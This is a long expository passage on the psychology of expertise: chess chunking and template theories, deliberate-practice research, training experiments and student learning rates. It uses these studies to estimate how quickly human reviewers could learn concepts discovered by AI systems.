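Chess players also memorize long sequences of opening moves. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimated how many. They used a chess program to find the first move that departed from published opening theory in each of 76,562 games played in 2008 by players rated between 1600 and 2399. They assumed that the player who departed knew the sequence up to that point. Players rated 1600 to 1799 left published theory after about 14 moves on average and masters after about 18, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

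Chassy and Gobet then calculated how many moves a player must memorise to be prepared to that depth. If the opponent has three reasonable choices at each turn and the player prepares one reply to each, the number of sequences triples each time the opponent moves. To a depth of 18 moves, the player would have to memorise 39,364 moves as White and 59,046 as Black, a total of 98,410.

If the opponent has only two reasonable choices at each turn, the total falls to 3,577, so the well-known figure of about 100,000 depends heavily on the number of choices assumed. As a check, Chassy and Gobet looked at two strong masters who could recognise nearly all the positions from their own recorded games, which suggested that each remembered about 30,000 moves. They considered three times that number plausible for openings. The psychologist Neil Charness had earlier estimated about 24,000, counting only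 main lines.

Here too, each further gain takes more learning than the last. By the same method, a player moving up from Class A to the next level must learn about 26,000 new moves, and then about 39,000 more to become a master. Each step deepens the player's knowledge by only about one move.

### From 111 hours to 11,000

At 8 seconds each, learning 50,000 chunks would take 400,000 seconds, or about 111 hours. But in a survey described in *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, players took an average of about 11,000 hours to reach master level, about a hundred times as long.

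Simon does not seem to have published this calculation, although his 2000 paper with Gobet contains both figures, 50,000 chunks and 8 seconds to learn each one. In 1973 he and Chase estimated "very roughly" that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. They knew of nobody who had become a grandmaster in much less than a decade.

Part of the gap may come from the number of chunks. With 300,000 chunks, the learning time rises to 667 hours. If each of 100,000 opening moves also took 8 seconds, the total would be about 890 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time study. Chassy and Gobet cite the number of chunks and opening moves as a reason why becoming a master takes years of hard work, but at 8 seconds per item, these numbers cannot be the whole explanation.

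Templates may account for much more. Gobet and Simon suggested in 1996 that learning one might take "perhaps of the order of hours", and that masters have several thousand. In a 2000 paper they wrote "at least several minutes, possibly much more". Learning 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours at two hours each, which is more than half of the surveyed average, but only 500 hours at ten minutes each. Nobody has measured the time directly, so templates could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

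A template takes longer to learn than a chunk because it has more parts. The player has to build up a core of about a dozen pieces, see enough variations to learn what changes, and attach plans, typical moves and strategic ideas. Gobet and Simon assume that each attachment takes the usual 5 to 10 seconds. For a reviewer, a template is probably a better model of a new concept than a single chunk is, so the modellers' guess of minutes to hours is more useful than the figure of 8 seconds per chunk.

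Several other explanations are possible, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Linking patterns to good moves.** Recognising a position helps little if the player doesn't know what to do next. In the chunking theory, each familiar pattern is a cue that suggests a move, and players must learn these links too. There is good evidence that players use practice to learn more than recognition. The player whom Charness tested twice, nine years apart, became far stronger while recall hardly changed. Chassy and Gobet also describe work by Bilalić and colleagues, who found that players remembered positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from openings they specialised in. Outside those openings, a grandmaster would play only at the level of a master.

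Strong players also get better at looking ahead. Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players searched much more deeply than weaker players in very complex positions, although earlier studies with simpler positions had found little or no difference. This shows that search is part of the skill, but not how many hours players need to develop it.

The logarithmic curve supports the rare-patterns explanation, at least in the simulations. A player who already knows the common patterns has to go through many positions to find a new one, and the 8 seconds do not include the time spent looking.

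The learning steps in CHREST only add to the network or enrich it, so the 111 hours include no time for relearning what has been forgotten. People do forget, but the two masters recognised their own games almost perfectly, which suggests that experts can retain a great deal, although having played the games probably helped. Opening knowledge also goes out of date as players find better moves, so even a master with a perfect memory would have to keep studying.

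The 111-hour estimate is for a learner who forms a chunk every 8 seconds without a break. A person may spend an hour at a chessboard without learning anything new, for instance while waiting for an opponent to move or playing through a familiar position. Some idle time is almost certain, but the models do not show how much.

Opening moves offer a rough test of these explanations, because they involve more memorising and less judgement than the rest of the game. Chassy and Gobet report that players are advised to spend a quarter to a half of their training time on openings. A master who followed that advice for all 11,000 hours would spend 2,750 to 5,500 hours on them. Spread over 98,410 moves, that is 100 to 200 seconds per move, or 13 to 25 times the 8 seconds. Players may not follow the advice, and the estimate of moves could be far too high. But a gap this large, even in memorised material,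 suggests that weak search skills and missing links to good moves are not the full explanation. Revision, keeping up to date and idle time probably matter too.

Dividing 11,000 hours by 50,000 chunks gives about 13 minutes per chunk, but this is a poor estimate of how long an expert needs to learn something new. It counts every hour of games, revision and search practice as time spent learning chunks, whereas the 8 seconds cover only the time it takes to store a pattern that the learner has already found. A more direct test is to follow beginners as they learn and compare them with the program, as researchers have done with two novices.

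### Long-term working memory

In 1995 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another explanation of expert memory, called long-term working memory. It grew out of experiments on people who had trained themselves to repeat long strings of digits. The best could repeat up to 100 digits read out at one per second, far too fast for someone who needs 8 seconds to form each new chunk.

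They prepared a retrieval structure, a set of fixed places in long-term memory where they could quickly put new items. Roman orators memorised speeches in a similar way, by linking the parts to places they knew well. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts in many fields develop such structures through practice and can then use long-term memory almost as if it were a larger short-term memory. In their theory, a chess master has a mental board of 64 squares and can put pieces straight onto it, as well as connect the position to knowledge of similar ones.

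Gobet, who developed the template theory with Simon, criticises this account. A full board has 32 pieces and the standard test lasts five seconds, so on a literal reading a master would have to store each piece in about 160 milliseconds. The other experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item. The theory also seems to predict that masters should do well on shuffled boards, since a mental board has a square for every piece. Even at one second per piece, a master could store a board of 26 pieces in under half a minute, but Gobet and Simon's masters placed only about 17 after a full minute.

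Gobet accepts a looser reading, in which masters put whole groups of pieces into the structure. This removes the problem of speed, but then recognising the groups explains most of the masters' recall, as in the template theory. Ericsson and Kintsch could also reply that a structure developed for real games need not work on meaningless positions.

Experiments with several boards give each side some support. Players who saw a series of positions for a few seconds each could usually remember only four or five of them reasonably well. This fits the template theory, in which short-term memory is small and must hold a pointer to one template for each board. But after Gobet and Simon trained one player to link each position to a famous player's name, the trained player could recall up to nine positions and as many as 160 pieces. An expert can apparently build a retrieval structure with training,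 although most chess masters do not seem to have one ready for this task.

For teaching, the important question is how quickly an expert can add knowledge. According to both theories, an expert can take in a new example of a familiar type very quickly. In template theory, the expert fills slots at a quarter of a second each, while in Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, the expert stores items in a structure they have already practised using.

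They differ more on unfamiliar material. In the template theory, masters and beginners both take 8 seconds to learn a new chunk, but a master can join larger groups at each step. To learn a new arrangement of 12 chess pieces, a beginner who has to join single pieces needs 11 steps, or 88 seconds. A master who already knows the three groups of four that make it up needs two steps, or 16 seconds. If none of the groups is familiar, the master has no advantage.

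In Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, experts have a further advantage because practice makes storing and retrieving information faster. But the gain is narrow, since a structure for memorising digits quickly does not help with other material. Gobet also points out that the theory gives no times for the separate steps in chess, so it cannot produce an estimate in hours.

If a mathematician reads an AI system's proof that applies a known technique to a new object, both theories predict that the mathematician will absorb the details quickly, because the technique provides a place for each of them. If the technique is new, the mathematician first has to build the structure that would hold those details. On the template theory, that could take from several minutes to hours, depending on how much of the technique is made up of familiar parts.

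## Records of how long experts practised

The figure of about 11,000 hours to become a chess master, roughly a hundred times what the chunk calculation predicts, comes from a questionnaire. Psychologists have asked musicians, athletes and chess players how much they practised and compared the answers with how good they became. This work led to two famous claims, that expertise takes ten years and that it takes 10,000 hours. If a single new idea took that long to learn, reviewers could never keep up with AI systems.

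### From a rough estimate to a rule

In 1973, Simon and Chase roughly estimated that a chess master had 10,000 to 50,000 hours of experience and a Class A player had 1,000 to 5,000. Their remark about a decade referred to grandmasters, who are much stronger than ordinary masters.

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) asked violinists, and then pianists, at a music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone in each year since taking up the instrument. By these estimates, the most accomplished musicians had averaged around 10,000 hours in total by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished groups.

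Ericsson and colleagues called this deliberate practice. A teacher sets exercises for something the student can improve. The student works on them alone between lessons, gets immediate feedback on each attempt, and tries again. Performing for an audience or playing for fun doesn't count. They argued that differences in the amount of deliberate practice largely explain differences in final performance, even among elite performers, and that such practice must continue for at least ten years.

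The popular 10,000-hour rule went further, and Ericsson contributed to it. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) quotes a 2007 article in which Ericsson and colleagues wrote that anyone hoping to win an international competition, however talented, needs "a minimum of 10 years (or 10,000 h)" of hard training. In 2008 the journalist Malcolm Gladwell called 10,000 hours the "magic number" of expertise in his bestseller *Outliers*.

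Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that there was no evidence for a magic number of hours, and complained that Gladwell had counted public performances and ordinary work as practice. Ericsson put the practice needed to win an international piano competition at about 25,000 hours. Some of the best musicians must have practised less than the average for their group, so that average can't be the minimum needed.

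The ten-year claim has exceptions too. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) point out that Magnus Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13, less than five years after his first tournament.

### The survey of Argentine chess players

Gobet and Campitelli gave a questionnaire to 104 players in Buenos Aires, from weak amateurs to three grandmasters. The players wrote down, for every year of their chess careers, how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had spent practising with others, including tournament games. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied the weekly hours by 52 and added up the years. They used old rating lists to find when players had first reached master level, and could work out the hours up to that point for 34 players.

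| Practice before reaching master level | Average | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4,325 | 728 | 16,120 |
| With others, including tournament games | 6,727 | 1,612 | 14,196 |
| Total | 11,053 | 3,016 | 23,608 |

The average total is near the bottom of Simon and Chase's range. But the slowest player needed almost eight times as many hours as the fastest, and Gobet and Campitelli think memory errors alone are very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

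These figures describe only the players who succeeded. Some others had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Players with no international rating reported an average of 8,303 hours, not far short of the 10,000 often cited, and had an average national rating of 1780, just below Class A.

Gobet and Campitelli fitted a formula to the whole sample, which helps to show how unusual the masters were:

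rating = 946 + 243 × log G + 168 × C

Here G is the hours of practice with others, the logarithm is to base 10, and C is 1 for anyone who has had a coach and 0 for everyone else. The masters had averaged 6,727 hours of practice with others when they reached 2200. For a typical coached player with that many hours, the formula gives a rating of about 2044, more than 150 points lower. The average of 11,053 hours is therefore probably less than an ordinary player would need, and such a player might never reach 2200.

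Practice nevertheless matters a great deal. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, Gobet credits it with 34% of the variance in rating, or how much ratings vary between players, but that figure is for eight variables together, including age, coaching and the number of chess books a player owned. Practice alone explains nearly as much of the variance. The correlation between rating and the logarithm of total practice was 0.57, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained, 32%.

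Some of the remaining variation appears early. Gobet describes a follow-up analysis of the same players in which, after three years of serious play, the future masters already had higher ratings than the players who stopped at expert level, although they had not practised more. The experts then improved little despite much further practice. Howard (2009) also found signs that natural talent limits how strong a chess player can become.

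Starting age also mattered. About one in four of those who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 became international masters or grandmasters, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Late starters still tended to have lower ratings after Gobet and Campitelli controlled for hours of practice. The handicap was much smaller for reaching a rating of 2000, which 55% of late starters and 76% of early starters did. An adult who has to learn a new field to review AI work may be at some disadvantage, but this probably doesn't rule out competence.

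### The dispute over deliberate practice

In their 2014 meta-analysis, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined the results of 88 studies to test how far practice explains differences in performance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in games and less than 1% in professions. They concluded that deliberate practice is important, "but not as important as has been argued".

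Ericsson replied that they had counted any structured activity meant to improve performance, when they should have counted only individual training, ideally under a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell point out that in one study of athletes, the total even included hours spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international ones but had received only an eighth as much individual coaching, an important difference that the combined total hides.

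This is a good objection, but Ericsson weakened it by applying it too broadly. According to Hambrick and colleagues, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had co-written or cited as evidence for deliberate practice. His definitions of deliberate practice also varied in whether a teacher had to design the exercises or performers could design their own.

In 2019, Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the data more carefully. They kept only the 14 results where the researchers had measured performance in a repeatable way and where the practice was aimed at that performance and was either solitary or individually supervised. The table compares the share of variance that practice explained in each version of the analysis. The last column shows the squares of the correlations that Ericsson and Harwell report.

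| Field | Original analysis, 2014 | After a correction in 2018 | Reanalysis, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 25% (5 results) |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 50% (3 results) |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 34% (5 results) |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 10% (1 result) |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | no result qualified |

For games, mostly chess, the choice of studies makes almost no difference. The two sides disagree much more about music and sports, where the reanalysis is based on a handful of results. The reanalysis also gives little support to the idea that a teacher is essential. Practice correlated with performance at 0.56 when a teacher or coach guided it and 0.51 when nobody did, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, in a study of 178 chess players, Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) found that hours of practice predict performance better when the practice suits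 the individual.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how accurately people remember their practice hours. If players misremember their hours, or if ratings are partly luck, the measured correlation will be lower than the true one. Researchers correct for this by dividing the explained variance by the reliability of each measure, where 1 would mean no error. Across all 14 results, practice explained about 29% of the variance. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for recalled hours and 0.8 for performance, so they divided 0.29 by 0.48 and got 61%. Hambrick and colleagues had assumed 0.8 for recalled hours in an earlier analysis. Using that value instead gives about 46%, which is less than half of the variance.

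Direct evidence on memory doesn't settle which value is right. Musicians' estimates of their weekly practice correlated 0.74 with diaries they then kept for a week, and chess players' estimates for the current year correlated 0.60 with diaries from three different weeks. When one group of researchers asked the same people twice about their past practice, the answers agreed well only for the most recent five years. The totals in the Argentine survey go back much further for many players, so the average is more trustworthy than any one player's figure.

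The empty cell for professions matters most for reviewers, who are professionals. The 1% figure does not show that training is useless to doctors or engineers. Ericsson and Harwell argue that many studies measured the wrong activities or relied on ratings by a single superior. People may also learn little from doing a job once they can do it adequately. It is therefore hard to estimate from practice records how many hours of study a working mathematician or security engineer needs to improve.

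Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The world's best had practised less in their own discipline and more in others when young than people just below them, and had progressed more slowly at first. The top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten of later years are nearly 90% different people.

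Hours and results could move in opposite directions within such a select group even if practice doesn't make people worse, because anyone who gets close to the top on fewer hours probably has some other advantage, such as talent or good coaching. Güllich and colleagues suggest, as one of several hypotheses, that varied early experience makes people better at learning later. If so, reviewers with a broad background might pick up unfamiliar ideas faster, but nobody has tested this on adults learning concepts found by AI.

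### What players do with their hours

Ericsson's strongest point is that an hour of one activity may be worth several hours of another. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a 2026 study in *Psychological Science*, tested this on 44,213 Chess.com players. It used the site's records of what each player did and when, along with the player's rating, so it didn't depend on players' memories. It compared playing games with activities that resemble deliberate practice, using multilevel models, a statistical method suited to repeated measurements of many people.

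Players spent more than 90% of their time on games, although the training activities as a group were 3.61 times as efficient for learning. Some training activities worked better than others.

This goes against part of the Argentine survey, where practice with others, including tournament games, predicted ratings slightly better than solitary study did, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Two earlier studies by Charness and colleagues found that solitary study was the best predictor. Tournament players also tend to analyse a game with their opponent afterwards, which may make a tournament game far more instructive than a quick game online. Schut, Russek and colleagues report in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* that online players learn more when they think for longer and when their experience is more diverse.

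If 3.61 is taken as the ratio of rating gained per hour of training to rating gained per hour of games, then 10 hours of training are worth about 36 hours of games. A player who spends 90 hours on games and 10 on training therefore gains as much as from 126 hours of games. Training alone might achieve the same in 126 / 3.61 = 35 hours, about a third of the time.

The saving would be smaller for the Argentine masters, who had already spent 39% of their hours studying alone. If all of that study was as efficient as the training on Chess.com, their average would fall from 11,053 hours to about 6,200 by the same calculation. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that players could stop playing games altogether and that the thousandth hour of training helps as much as the first.

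The people who train may also differ from those who only play. A player who has just decided to get serious might start doing exercises, join a club and buy a book in the same month, but the website records only the exercises. Controlled training experiments are better evidence about teaching because the experimenters decide who trains and how.

### A whole skill or one more idea

All of these totals start from the beginner stage, so they include time spent on learning how the pieces move, on years of childhood games and on every idea that turned out to be of little use. An expert reviewer has already put in those hours.

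Ratings are also too coarse to show whether someone has learned a single idea. By the Argentine formula, a player who goes from 10,000 to 11,000 hours of practice with others gains only about 10 points. That gain can understate what the player learned, because a rating is an average over every kind of position. A grandmaster could learn a new plan in an afternoon and see no change in rating for months, because the plan fits only a few games.

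For comparison, Hambrick and colleagues describe a college student who could repeat 7 random digits at first and 79 after a little over 200 hours of training. This skill is narrow and very different from judging a plan, but the case shows that people may need much less time when they train for one thing.

The whole-career figures would become relevant if AI systems built up a field with no human experts. Suppose a proof depends on forty new ideas, each of which uses the ones before it. A reviewer would have to learn much of the field from the beginning, which might take thousands of hours. The large differences between learners would matter too. If some people need only an eighth of the time that others do, choosing the right reviewers could save more time than any improvement in teaching, although the evidence from young chess players suggests that these people are hard to identify early.

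Experts also have to spend time keeping what they know. Ericsson and Harwell describe a comparison of young expert pianists, who had practised alone for an average of 17,927 hours, with experts aged 52 to 68, who had practised alone for 57,739. The older pianists played no better. Those who still practised 10 to 15 hours a week could match the younger ones on tasks representative of musical performance. Practice over the last ten years predicted performance better than total lifetime practice.

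A mathematician's knowledge may last longer without practice than a pianist's skill, which depends on trained movements. Reviewers who use an idea in their daily work will also remember it without extra study. But a reviewer who learns dozens of AI-discovered concepts and uses each only occasionally will have to restudy them, which leaves fewer hours a week for learning new ones.

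## Training experiments and how far teaching can speed learning

Training experiments give a better measure of how long one piece of learning takes than practice records do, because a researcher chooses the material, counts the hours and tests the learner along the way. Practice records can't show this because they combine years of games, study and idle time. Researchers can also use training experiments to compare ways of teaching.

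### Two beginners, fifteen sessions

For *In Search of Templates*, Gobet and Jackson trained two psychology students, CE and JD, who had never taken an interest in chess and did not know the rules. In each session, the student studied 20 positions from masters' games for 90 seconds each, rebuilding each one on a computer before moving to the next. A test followed with 20 positions, each shown for five seconds. Sixteen were real positions, most of them new to the student, and four had their pieces shuffled.

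Gobet and Jackson fitted a curve to each student's test scores on the real positions:

CE: P = 18.1 × N^0.24

JD: P = 17.7 × N^0.32

Here P is the percentage of pieces recalled and N is the session number. The curves start at about 18% for both students and reach 35% for CE and 42% for JD after 15 sessions. Their scores on shuffled boards hardly rose. Both students recalled about three chunks per position or fewer throughout, but their largest chunks grew from about four pieces to eight for CE and from about six to nine for JD.

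Gobet and Jackson then ran CHREST, the computer model that learns chess patterns chunk by chunk, on the same positions and for the same training time as each student. It acquired 4,772 chunks and 107 templates when simulating CE, and 5,811 chunks and 111 templates when simulating JD. Its recall was similar to theirs, although it learned somewhat more slowly and its largest chunks were smaller.

This is some evidence for the estimate that a new chunk takes about 8 seconds to learn. CE trained for 10 to 13 hours over the 15 sessions, so the program formed a chunk every 8 or 9 seconds of training, and CE learned slightly faster than the program. Eight seconds seems about right for storing a pattern when study is this concentrated. The hundredfold gap between 111 hours of chunk learning and the 11,000 hours that masters report must then come mostly from something else, such as learning which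 moves go with which patterns. But nobody can count the students' own chunks, and many of the program's chunks were tiny, since it had to learn even the location of a single pawn in steps.

The program also built one template for every six to nine minutes of training, at the low end of the modellers' guess of minutes to hours. These templates held only pieces, with no plans or typical moves. About half of the larger groups that the students rebuilt during training matched a template, as did about 30% of those they rebuilt during the tests. Most of the matching pieces belonged to the templates' fixed core, so the experiment gives little evidence that templates have slots.

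### Forecasting from a learning curve

Gobet and Jackson fitted power functions, the usual description of how practice improves performance. These have the form P = a × N^b, where P is the score in session N, a is the score in the first session, and b sets how quickly the score rises with practice. Each doubling of the number of sessions multiplies the score by 2^b, which is 1.18 for CE and 1.25 for JD. After session 15, CE would therefore need another 15 sessions to repeat the proportional gain made between sessions 1 and 2.

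It is tempting to ask when the two students would have reached the 93% of de Groot's grandmaster. Rearranging the formula gives

N = (P / a)^(1/b)

which comes to about 900 sessions for CE and 180 for JD. The students started at almost the same score, so the fivefold difference comes almost entirely from a difference of 0.08 in the exponent. A session took roughly an hour, so the forecasts are also roughly in hours.

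The table shows how much these forecasts change with small changes in the assumptions. The last row uses a logarithmic curve drawn through each student's fitted scores at sessions 1 and 15. This curve adds the same number of points each time the number of sessions doubles.

| Curve | Sessions for CE to reach 93% | Sessions for JD to reach 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Power function as fitted | about 900 | about 180 |
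| Exponent lower by 0.02 | about 1,700 | about 250 |
| Exponent higher by 0.02 | about 540 | about 130 |
| Logarithmic curve | about 200,000 | about 4,300 |

Fifteen sessions are too few to show which curve is right. Gobet (2001), in *Chunk hierarchies and retrieval structures*, points out that real data are often too weak to distinguish power functions from logarithmic ones. Neither function can hold forever. JD's power function, for example, passes 100% at about session 225. The forecasts lie far beyond the data and are useful mainly as a warning that extending a curve from a few hours of learning to expert level can give almost any answer.

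Averaging can also misrepresent how individuals learn. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, students practising the same musical pitch averaged 65.6% right on the first attempt, 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth. Some students stopped early, so the later averages describe only those who kept going. The study also cites work by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, who showed that individual learners usually fit an exponential curve better, one that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap with each attempt. Averaging many such curves produces something closer to a power function, which flattens more slowly than any one person's progress.

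### Master-level recall without a master's skill

One novice got much further than CE and JD. In *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, Ericsson (1988) describes a study he did with Harris of BB, a student who knew only the names of the chess pieces and how they move. In hour-long sessions about three times a week, she looked at roughly ten middle-game positions for five seconds each and rebuilt them from memory.

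BB recalled 18% of the pieces in the first session and 67% by the end of 43 sessions, compared with about 64% for Chase and Simon's master. She took fewer than 50 hours to reach a score that usually takes thousands of hours of chess, although the 1973 master was out of practice and later masters averaged 92%. At session 43, CE's curve gives 45% and JD's gives 59%, so BB learned faster than either, perhaps because she practised the five-second task itself. She continued at intervals through the summer and autumn, and her recall stayed at about 60%, which a power function fitted to the spring sessions would not have predicted.

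Ericsson and Harris asked BB what she noticed. She looked for pieces still on their starting squares, pawns in a diagonal line, and a bishop tucked behind its pawns, and she made up names for such patterns, including "candlestick". She found an average of four patterns in a position, each with about four pieces. These patterns were among the most common in master games, but she did not use the attacks and defences that a chess player sees. Her recall of shuffled boards stayed between 13% and 16%.

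Saariluoma and Laine (2001), in *Novice construction of chess memory*, had two novices teach themselves 500 positions over several months, for 15 to 30 minutes a day. Their recall rose from 16% to between 40% and 50%, with most of the gain in the first 100 to 150 positions. One spent about three minutes on each position and the other about five, or roughly 25 and 42 hours in all. Gobet and Jackson's students, CE and JD, reached similar scores after 300 positions and less time. They were tested after every position, which may have helped, but with two people in each study the comparison is weak. Gobet also notes that Saariluoma and Laine's novices already knew some chess, and that nobody checked how well they had learned each position.

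These studies show that people can learn recognition without the rest of chess skill. Within a few dozen hours, a person can learn to take in a position as a master does and still be unable to tell who is winning. A test for reviewers therefore has to include questions that someone like BB would fail.

### Memory for digits

Researchers have followed a few learners for much longer on a simpler task. One was SF, the college student and runner who learned to repeat 79 digits. According to *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), he practised about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second. When SF repeated a list correctly, the next one was a digit longer, and when he failed it was a digit shorter.

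For four days SF repeated the digits to himself like everyone else, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day he began to turn groups of digits into running times, and his score jumped. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages and dates for groups that could not be times. After 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the digits as times, ages or dates. Another student who never found such a method hardly improved and soon quit.

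SF's hours of practice therefore gave him both a method and the speed to use it, and other people can learn the method from a teacher. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average memories who learned to recall strings of 80 to 90 digits after instruction based on Chase and Ericsson's theory. The choice of method also seems to matter among the best performers. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world class memorist* describes Feng Wang, who won the World Memory Championship by recalling 300 digits read at one per second and recalled 200 in the laboratory. The researchers attributed his lead over earlier trainees to his use of well-known memory techniques and to training that concentrated on speed.

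Very little of SF's skill carried over to other material, and his span for random consonants was still about seven, the same as his span for digits at the start. Ericsson describes a waiter, JC, whose skill transferred better. JC could remember up to 20 dinner orders without writing them down by grouping the items by category, for instance turning the initials of four salad dressings into a word. Ericsson and Polson replaced the dishes with animals, flowers, metals and lengths of time, keeping the same number of options and the same kind of order among them. After two or three sessions, JC did about as well as he had with dinner orders. When they arranged the material so that his methods no longer fitted, his performance fell sharply.

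This means that a reviewer who has learned ten ideas from one family should learn the eleventh faster, but may be no faster at learning an idea with a different structure. In an estimate of the reviewer's catch-up time, the hours per concept would then fall within each family and rise again at the start of a new one.

DD, another runner whom Chase, Ericsson and later Staszewski studied, raised his span from 8 digits to 104 with around 800 hours of practice in the 1980s. *Effects of 30 Years of Disuse on Exceptional Memory Performance* (2018) describes how much of this skill remained after about 30 years with essentially no practice. On the first day of testing DD could repeat only 10 digits, but over the next three days he got back to 19. SF had needed 39 days to reach a best of 22. Comparing two different people is rough, but it suggests that relearning takes much less practice than learning.

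### Practice in tutoring software

Chess positions and digits are unusual things to learn. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, studied ordinary schoolwork in mathematics, science and languages. Their 27 datasets came from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, and contained 1.3 million answers by 6,946 learners between late primary school and college.

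The researchers divided each subject into small skills called knowledge components. Working out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, requires knowing that multiplication comes before subtraction. They counted one practice opportunity each time a student attempted a task that required a given skill and got feedback on the answer. Most students had already had a lecture or a reading on the material.

Koedinger and colleagues measured success in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On this scale they assumed that each student improves in a straight line:

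log odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier opportunities

The typical student started at 0.638 in log odds, which is about 65% correct, and gained 0.09 per opportunity, or about 2.5 percentage points at first. Koedinger and colleagues defined mastery as 80% correct, or 1.386 in log odds, so this student would need (1.386 − 0.638) / 0.09, or 8.3 opportunities. Their figure is 7.24 because it is the median of separate calculations for each dataset. The mean was 12.27 because students in some datasets needed far more.

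Students started with very different levels of knowledge but improved at similar rates. Those at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge got 55% right and needed about 13 opportunities to reach mastery, while those at the 75th percentile got 75% right and needed about four. By contrast, students at the 25th percentile of learning rate needed 7.89 opportunities, and those at the 75th needed 6.94. Learning rates varied much more between skills than between students.

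Later work partly confirms this. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali applied the same model to more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. They again found small differences in learning rate, but they covered only six topics and warned that the model is new and had trouble estimating the average starting level. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which used data from 612,000 interactions with college chemistry software, also found that starting knowledge varied a lot and learning rate hardly at all.

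Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious difficulty in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original figures, then repeated the analysis using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where the two analyses could be compared, the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, and the average learning rate also rose.

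One likely reason is that learning curves flatten, so a straight line fitted to the first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to a hundred. The amount of practice also depends on how well a student is doing. Many programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so students who learn quickly have shorter records than those who struggle. Lee and colleagues did not try to decide between these explanations.

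Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the learning rate measures only learning during practice. If one student understands most of a lecture and another understands little of it, the difference counts as starting knowledge, even though the first student learned faster. This matters for reviewers, who would probably begin with an explanation of an AI system's idea and might understand much of it from that alone.

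So the claim that everyone learns at the same speed is too strong, but the data still suggest that knowing related material saves more time than being a fast learner. The spread in learning speed is so small that doubling it still leaves it modest beside the difference between 13 opportunities and four. Differences in prior knowledge may also explain some of the eightfold range in the hours Argentine players needed to become chess masters, since the hour counts didn't measure what players already knew or how useful each hour was.

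The figures allow a rough estimate of teaching time. Suppose an idea found by an AI system breaks down into 20 skills that a reviewer lacks, each skill takes seven opportunities, and each opportunity takes two minutes. The reviewer would need 280 minutes, a little under five hours. A reviewer who already had 15 of the skills would need 70 minutes. The number of skills and the two minutes per opportunity are invented, and nobody has divided a concept from AlphaZero or an AI-written proof into skills in this way.

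A reviewer would also need to be right more than 80% of the time. On the same straight line, going from 65% to 95% correct takes about 26 opportunities, compared with eight to reach 80%. The real number is probably higher, since learning slows with practice. The accuracy required of a reviewer could therefore affect the hours of training as much as the difficulty of the idea does.

### Choosing what learners practise

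The amount of practice a learner needs depends on the kind of practice. *Beyond Repetition* (Yadav, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) analysed 30,198 interactions by 32 students in a graduate course and found that students applied their knowledge to new cases significantly better after practising with new questions than with repeated ones. This fits the finding that chess players partly tie their patterns to particular squares. A learner who sees an idea in only one setting may tie it to that setting.

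The psychologist Philip Kellman has built training around this. In his perceptual learning modules, a learner sees a case, classifies it within seconds, finds out whether the answer was right, and moves straight to a different case. Learners get little explanation, and the cases keep changing so that only what they have in common is worth learning. In a 1994 study, Kellman and Mary Kaiser used such exercises to teach people who had never flown to read aircraft instruments. After no more than a few hours, the novices read combinations of instruments as accurately as experienced pilots, and faster.

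That is far less than the hundreds of hours that the pilots had flown, but they had spent those hours learning to fly, not just to read instruments. As with BB, the training quickly taught the part of the skill that consists of recognition. It would be a mistake to expect training to speed up the learning of judgement as much. Training exercises on Chess.com save less time, but the saving applies to a whole skill.

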